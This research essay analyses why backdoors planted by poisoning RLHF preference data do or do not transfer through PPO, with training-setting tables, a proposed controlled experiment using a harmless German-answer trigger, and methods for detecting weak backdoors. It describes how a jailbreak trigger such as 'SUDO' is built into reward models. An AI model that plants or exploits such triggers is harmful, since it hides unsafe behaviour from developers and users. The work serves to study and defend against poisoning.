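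The result also suggests why the attack failed at 4%. The 4% reward model reversed more rankings than the 3% one, and the plots of score margins suggest that it reversed them more strongly, so its optimal policy should comply at least as often. Since a second epoch was enough to bring out the backdoor at 3%, the policy at 4% had probably not reached its optimum after one. This reasoning doesn't extend to 0.5% or 1%, where the gap may have been too small to bring out the backdoor however long the run.

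The comparison assumes that both runs used the same $\beta$, but Rando and Tramèr don't state their $\beta$ or their learning rate. If the learning rate fell over the course of each run, it stayed high for longer in the two-epoch run, so that run wasn't just the one-epoch run with extra steps at the end. The two-epoch result also comes from a single run.

Some responses from the successful 5% run also look as if the policy had not finished training. Rando and Tramèr print several very long, repetitive responses and remark that these resemble the output of models before RLHF. All of them are answers to triggered prompts from the 7B policy with 5% poison. Its replies to ordinary prompts were mostly short, as were the 10% policies' replies to triggered ones. PPO at 5% may have stopped the policy from learning to refuse after the trigger, but not yet trained it much towards anything else. However,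 Rando and Tramèr hand-picked the long responses to illustrate problems, so these may not be typical.

### How long were the other runs?

The table gives the training settings for the experiments on Anthropic's harmless comparisons. The number of updates is the dataset size, about 42,500, divided by the batch size and multiplied by the number of epochs. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

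| Experiment | β | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Not given | Not given | Not given | 1 or 2 | Not given |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | 0.3 | 0.00008, LoRA | 16 | 1 | About 2,700 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 0.1 | 0.000005, whole model | 16 | 1 | About 2,700 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | 0.1 | 0.0000141, LoRA | 16 | 2–5 | 5,300–13,300 |

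Sanderson and colleagues also tested their PPO policies after 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 steps, which doesn't fit with a run of about 2,700 updates. If each step was an update on 16 prompts, the run made almost three passes over the data, not one. If a step covered only part of a batch, 7,500 steps could fit into one pass. They don't define "step", so it is hard to say whether their run was longer than Rando and Tramèr's.

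The plot of attack success rate over training covers only policies that already had a backdoor from SFT. When PPO used a clean reward model, the scores of triggered responses had moved to a clean model's level at all three checkpoints. PPO had evidently changed the policy a great deal by step 2,500, so the learning rate wasn't too low to have an effect.

The run may still have been too short to create a backdoor from scratch. In the simple model above, with a gap of the same size, rising from 0.1% compliance to 50% takes almost 40 times as long as falling from 90% to 10%. A curve for the attack that poisoned only the comparisons would show whether compliance was still rising when training stopped, but the plots don't include one.

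Because they used a high $\beta$, an unfinished run is a less convincing explanation for that attack's failure. A policy that has learned to refuse from 4,500 examples may comply less than 0.1% of the time. In that case, even a fully trained policy would comply with most triggered requests only if the reward gap exceeded 2 points. A reward model could produce a gap that large, but nothing in their results suggests that theirs did.

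The small batches may also have slowed training. The ICML paper *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* lists a large batch first among the factors that improve PPO's performance. In a batch of 16 with 5% poison, fewer than one prompt on average contains the trigger, and 44% of batches contain none.

DPO experiments give some indirect evidence about training length. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the poisoned examples at random, extra epochs strengthened the backdoor at a 4% poisoning rate but barely did so at 0.5%, so more training doesn't make every attack work. They also found that a lower $\beta$ strengthened the backdoor at 4% and 5%, as the formula predicts. The comparison with PPO is loose because each extra DPO epoch trains the policy on the attacker's chosen responses again, while an extra PPO epoch only gives the policy another chance to produce such responses itself.

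### The cost of training for longer

Longer training might help an attacker by strengthening the backdoor, but it also lets the policy exploit the reward model's accidental errors, a problem known as over-optimisation. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ applies to every response that the reward model overrates, whether or not an attacker planted the error. At $\beta = 0.1$, a meaningless reply that scores one point too high becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to other replies, just as compliance did in the example. *Alignment Tampering* reports a related effect without an attacker. When annotators prefer biased responses for their quality, reinforcement learning on the resulting reward can amplify the bias.

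A common result of over-optimisation is mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small $\beta$ can make the collapse worse, because the optimal policy may spread its probability over many good responses in proportions that a real model can't reproduce, whereas the model can easily put nearly all its probability on one good response. The prediction is qualitative and concerns rewards of 0 or 1, but Rando and Tramèr's policies, with their stock refusals, look like examples of the same collapse.

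Collapse can work for or against the attacker. A policy that settles on refusing every harmful request, with or without the trigger, will learn little about the backdoor from another epoch. If the policy settles on agreeing whenever the trigger is present, the backdoor becomes more reliable but perhaps less useful. Rando and Tramèr print responses from their 13B policy, trained at a 5% poisoning rate, that promise to help and then stop. Sanderson and colleagues would count these as successes, so a longer run could raise the attack success rate while making the answers less harmful.

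Degenerate text also gives developers a reason to stop training early or raise the KL coefficient $\beta$, and either choice would weaken a backdoor they don't know about. Rando and Tramèr tuned $\beta$ and the length of training to avoid such text, which may have weakened their backdoor.

A degenerate policy is not always a sign that training went on for too long, because bugs can cause similar problems. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* re-examined the code of another RLHF study and argued that major bugs had made its setup unrealistic and prone to reward exploitation.

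More stable versions of PPO weaken the developer's reason to stop early. According to a summary of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a version with a token-level KL penalty and several other safeguards stayed stable for 10,000 steps, while plain PPO did not. The summary gives a penalty weight of about 0.05, at which a policy that starts at 0.1% compliance needs a reward gap of about 0.35 points to end up complying half the time. A stable run also gives the policy more time to reach that rate.

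## What experiment would tell the explanations apart?

Few published experiments change one possible cause at a time. Rando and Tramèr did when they added a second epoch of PPO at 3% poison. But in both their experiments and those of Sanderson and colleagues, raising the poisoning rate strengthened the reward model's backdoor and also made the trigger more common in PPO's prompts. An experimenter could separate the explanations by starting from a run in which the backdoor fails to transfer and changing only one setting.

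### A harmless target behaviour

The target behaviour can be harmless. Answering in German when the trigger is present would work well, because software can identify the language of a response almost without error. The experimenter can also control how often the policy answers in German at the start by adding a few German answers to the SFT data. Longer answers make a useful second target because a policy always samples some of them, so a lack of examples can't explain a failure.

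In the jailbreak experiments, the untriggered prompts trained the policy against the target behaviour. The clean comparisons should reproduce that by including many pairs in which an English answer beats a German one.

A policy may resist harmful requests for reasons that don't apply to German, so a few final runs should repeat the most informative settings with refusals instead of German.

### Five changes

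The baseline could copy Rando and Tramèr's failed run, which put the trigger in 3% of about 42,500 prompts and trained for one epoch of PPO. The baseline would use one rollout per prompt. If the German backdoor appears anyway, the experimenter can weaken the poison in the comparisons until it no longer does.

The first change is to use a reward model ten times as large, trained on the same comparisons, with the same policy. A larger model may also give a larger triggered reward gap, so size and strength could change together. To test strength alone, the experimenter can take a clean reward model and add a fixed bonus whenever the prompt contains the trigger and the response is in German. (Multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't isolate the trigger, because it has the same effect as lowering β on every prompt.)

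To vary the trigger's frequency, the experimenter keeps the poisoned reward model frozen and puts the trigger into 12% of the PPO prompts.

Raising the starting probability is trickier. A little extra SFT can make German answers ten times as common after the trigger, but it would normally also lower the KL penalty for German, which is the same problem as in Sanderson and colleagues' comparison of clean and poisoned SFT data. The solution is to keep the original SFT model as the reference for the penalty and to build the reward model from it too. The policy that maximises the objective then stays the same, and only the number of German rollouts changes.

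The last two changes are to sample 32 rollouts per prompt instead of one, keeping the number of updates the same, and to train for eight epochs instead of one. The learning rate should stay constant so that the longer run differs from the shorter one only in having more steps.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The final column combines all five changes.

| Explanation | Larger reward model | Trigger in 12% of prompts | Target ten times as common at the start | 32 rollouts per prompt | Eight epochs | All five |
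| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward too weak | Backdoor, if the gap grows | Little change | Some German at first, then it fades | No change | Settles at a low rate | Backdoor, if the gap grows |
| Trigger too rare | Some help, if the gap grows | Backdoor | Some help, but other prompts may undo it | Little change | Slow rise or none | Backdoor |
| Policy never samples the target | No change | Some help | Backdoor, early | Backdoor | Backdoor, late | Backdoor |
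| Run too short | Faster rise, if the gap grows | Faster rise | Faster rise | Little change | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| PPO is robust in itself | No backdoor | No backdoor | No backdoor | No backdoor | No backdoor | No backdoor |

If more than one explanation is right, making only one change might not be enough to produce the backdoor. If the backdoor appears with all five changes but not with any one alone, the experimenter can undo them one at a time to find out which are necessary.

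In the last row, "robust in itself" can reasonably mean that the policy does not learn the target behaviour even when the reward model scores it well above the alternatives, the trigger is common and the policy samples the behaviour often. If that happened, the next step would be to train on the same prompts and rewards with a plain policy gradient method. If that method learned the backdoor, the protection would probably come from PPO's limit on step size.

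### One row worked through

Suppose the baseline policy answers in German on 0.1% of triggered prompts, and each German rollout makes German 20% more likely. The policy needs about 1,000 triggered rollouts to produce its first German answer, 833 more for the second, 694 for the third, and so on. German would reach 50% after about 6,000 triggered rollouts in total. The baseline run has only 1,275, so it probably won't reach 50%.

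A larger reward model doesn't make the first German answer come sooner, so the run still fails. Putting the trigger into 12% of the prompts gives 5,100 triggered rollouts, close enough to the 6,000 needed that the run could succeed or fail by chance. If the policy starts out answering in German 1% of the time, it needs only about 600 triggered rollouts and reaches that number halfway through the epoch. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt gives 40,800 triggered rollouts, far more than enough. Training for eight epochs gives 10,200, and the backdoor should appear in about the fifth epoch.

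This calculation ignores the KL penalty and the effect of the untriggered prompts. It also assumes that a German rollout has as much weight in a large batch as in a small one. Each rollout may have less weight in a larger average, so extra German rollouts could help less than you would expect from their number.

### What to record during training

Three measurements would help show why a run failed, which the final attack success rate can't do. Each is taken at regular checkpoints and only on triggered prompts.

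The first measurement is the triggered reward gap on responses that the policy wrote itself. If the policy never writes German, the experimenter can supply the first few German words and let it continue. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes checking for a backdoor by scoring the same two responses with and without the trigger to see whether their order reverses. Given the gap and β, the formula for the fully trained policy roughly predicts how much German PPO should eventually produce.

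The experiment should report the number of hits in the training rollouts along with the hit rate. If there are no hits, the policy had no examples to learn from. If there are hundreds and the rate still stays flat, something other than sampling is preventing the policy from learning.

The third measurement is the KL divergence from the reference model. Raising the rate of German from 0.1% to 50% produces a divergence of about 2.8 on triggered prompts, but only 3% of prompts contain the trigger, so the average over all prompts rises by only 0.08. The experimenter should therefore measure the divergence separately on triggered prompts and on the same prompts without the trigger. If the two match, the trigger probably has no effect on the policy. If the divergence is much larger with the trigger but the hit rate hasn't moved, the policy has learned some other response to the trigger, perhaps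 a stock reply.

### When the measures disagree

Rando and Tramèr judged their attack by how much the trigger lowered the average score from a clean reward model. An odd string can lower that score without being the trigger. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest to find the triggers in five LLaMA-2 7B models, each trained with 25% of the harmless comparisons poisoned. As a baseline, they tried random strings on every model. The table gives the average clean-reward scores.

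| Model | No trigger | Random strings | Real trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 |

The random strings caused 2% to 30% of the drop that the real trigger caused. One team found a string that lowered model 4's score further than its real trigger did, though it shared no tokens with that trigger. An evaluation therefore needs to test each prompt with a control string as well as with nothing added. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model, as Rando and Tramèr did, doesn't rule out that a poisoned model reacts to any strange text.

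Neither measure can replace the other, because judged attack success has a different weakness. It counts a vague promise to help the same as a detailed answer. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO runs, more SFT poison made triggered responses score worse even where the success rates were similar.

Greedy decoding can hide a backdoor completely. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) sampled 1,024 responses to a harmful request from each of three models. For every model, the average sampled response was more toxic than the greedy one. The paper also tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The training appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but sampled responses still included correct answers.

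The choice of decoding doesn't always matter. In *PoisonForge* (2026), which covers poisoned instruction tuning, the average attack success rate was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling. The backdoored behaviour was already common enough to appear with either method. Greedy decoding is most misleading when the behaviour is still rare, as it would be in a policy that has only begun to learn a backdoor.

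### How much can 224 prompts rule out?

Suppose that a policy gives one sampled response to each of 224 triggered prompts and none shows the target behaviour. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{224}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/224} \approx 1.3\%$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Scholten and colleagues recommend for such tests. Starting at 1.3%, the policy in the worked example would need fewer than 500 triggered rollouts to reach 50%. Zero successes in 224 prompts therefore can't distinguish a policy that never shows the behaviour from one that PPO could easily train to show it more often. With Sanderson and colleagues' 250 prompts, the bound is 1.2%.

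The bound also depends on random sampling. With greedy decoding, it limits only the share of prompts on which the target behaviour is the most likely response.

Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples in which the rare outcome never occurs. Some newer methods need far fewer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each response by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a second model. It repeatedly shifts its samples towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare outcome.

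Testing on more prompts doesn't make up for having only one training run. Suppose PPO had an even chance of producing a backdoor at both 4% and 5% poison. One run at each rate would then fail at 4% and succeed at 5% a quarter of the time, which would look like a threshold. Rando and Tramèr saw the change between these rates in both their 7B and 13B policies, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But they may have trained both policies with the same 7B reward models, in which case an unlucky reward model at 4% would have affected both.

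Running five random seeds at each setting would help a lot. If all five runs fail at one setting and all five succeed at another, chance would produce that result at most about once in 1,000 tries. Five failures alone are much weaker evidence, because they are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. The seeds should vary for both the reward model and PPO.

### Finding a backdoor in the response probabilities

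A language model assigns a probability to any response, including ones it almost never writes. An evaluator can therefore calculate how likely the model is to answer a given prompt with a prewritten German response.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, use these probabilities to work out what a model's training has rewarded. They turn the formula for the fully trained policy around. If training makes a response more likely than it was in the reference model, it has in effect rewarded that response. For a target response $y_t$ and a safe response $y_s$, the implicit reward gap is

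$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}$$

(Xie and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.) A positive value means training has favoured the target response over the safe one. In a fully trained policy, multiplying the value by β gives the gap in the reward model's units. In a partly trained policy, the value shows how far the policy has moved.

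For example, suppose PPO raises the target behaviour from 0.01% to 0.5% on triggered prompts and lowers it to 0.005% on the same prompts without the trigger. Sampling 224 responses would miss the backdoor about a third of the time, and greedy decoding would miss it every time. But the implicit gap would be about 3.9 with the trigger and −0.7 without it, so the evaluator could see that the policy was learning the backdoor even though it still almost never produced the target behaviour.

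Xie and colleagues tested this on the five models from the trigger-finding contest, with the original LLaMA-2 7B as the reference. Without a trigger, the implicit reward was higher for the harmful response than for the harmless one on about 20% of prompts. This share rose to around 40% with another model's trigger and to nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

Xie and colleagues' experiment shows that the measure reacts to a backdoor, but not that it finds one that ordinary sampling would miss, because the models had strong backdoors that sampling reveals. The poisoned models had also written the harmful responses themselves with the real trigger in the prompt, so these responses were almost bound to be likely when the trigger was present. The 40% figure is another reason to use control strings.

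Later work shows that the measure can also overstate a backdoor. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models to criticise AI whenever a prompt was about AI, with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. After training, Pythia-2.8B assigned a higher probability to the critical response than to the neutral one on 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 99.6%. Yet they criticised AI on only 30% and 7% of new prompts, respectively. The models may have learned those particular pairs without generalising. A response can also become more likely than the alternative while both remain very unlikely.

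To guard against this, an evaluator should use new prompts and several target responses that the poisoned policy didn't write. The evaluator should also check that the method detects a known change. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) did this by changing the values of a small model and confirming that the change showed up in its probabilities. For PPO, the known change could be a weak backdoor planted through SFT.

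This analysis could come before any new training. If the weights of Rando and Tramèr's failed policies at 3% and 4% poisoning still exist, comparing them with the SFT model could show whether "SUDO" had started to raise the probability of compliance. A clear rise would suggest that the runs stopped too early. No rise would be harder to interpret, because a weak reward, a lack of compliant rollouts and a robust PPO would explain it equally well.

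### What a robustness claim should report

A paper that claims PPO resists a poisoned reward model should report at least the following:

- whether the SFT data contained poison, and how often the policy showed the target behaviour on triggered prompts before PPO
- the number of triggered prompts in PPO, their share of all prompts, and the number of rollouts for each
- β, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of updates
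- the triggered reward gap on the policy's own responses
- the number of hits, the hit rate and the KL divergence on triggered prompts throughout training
- the result of a run several times as long
- the final attack success rate from sampled responses, with a confidence interval, for prompts with the trigger, with a control string and with nothing added
- the implicit reward gap on new prompts
- results from several seeds, including different seeds for the reward model
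- one setting in which the same code does transfer a backdoor, so that a failure elsewhere can't be due to a broken training run
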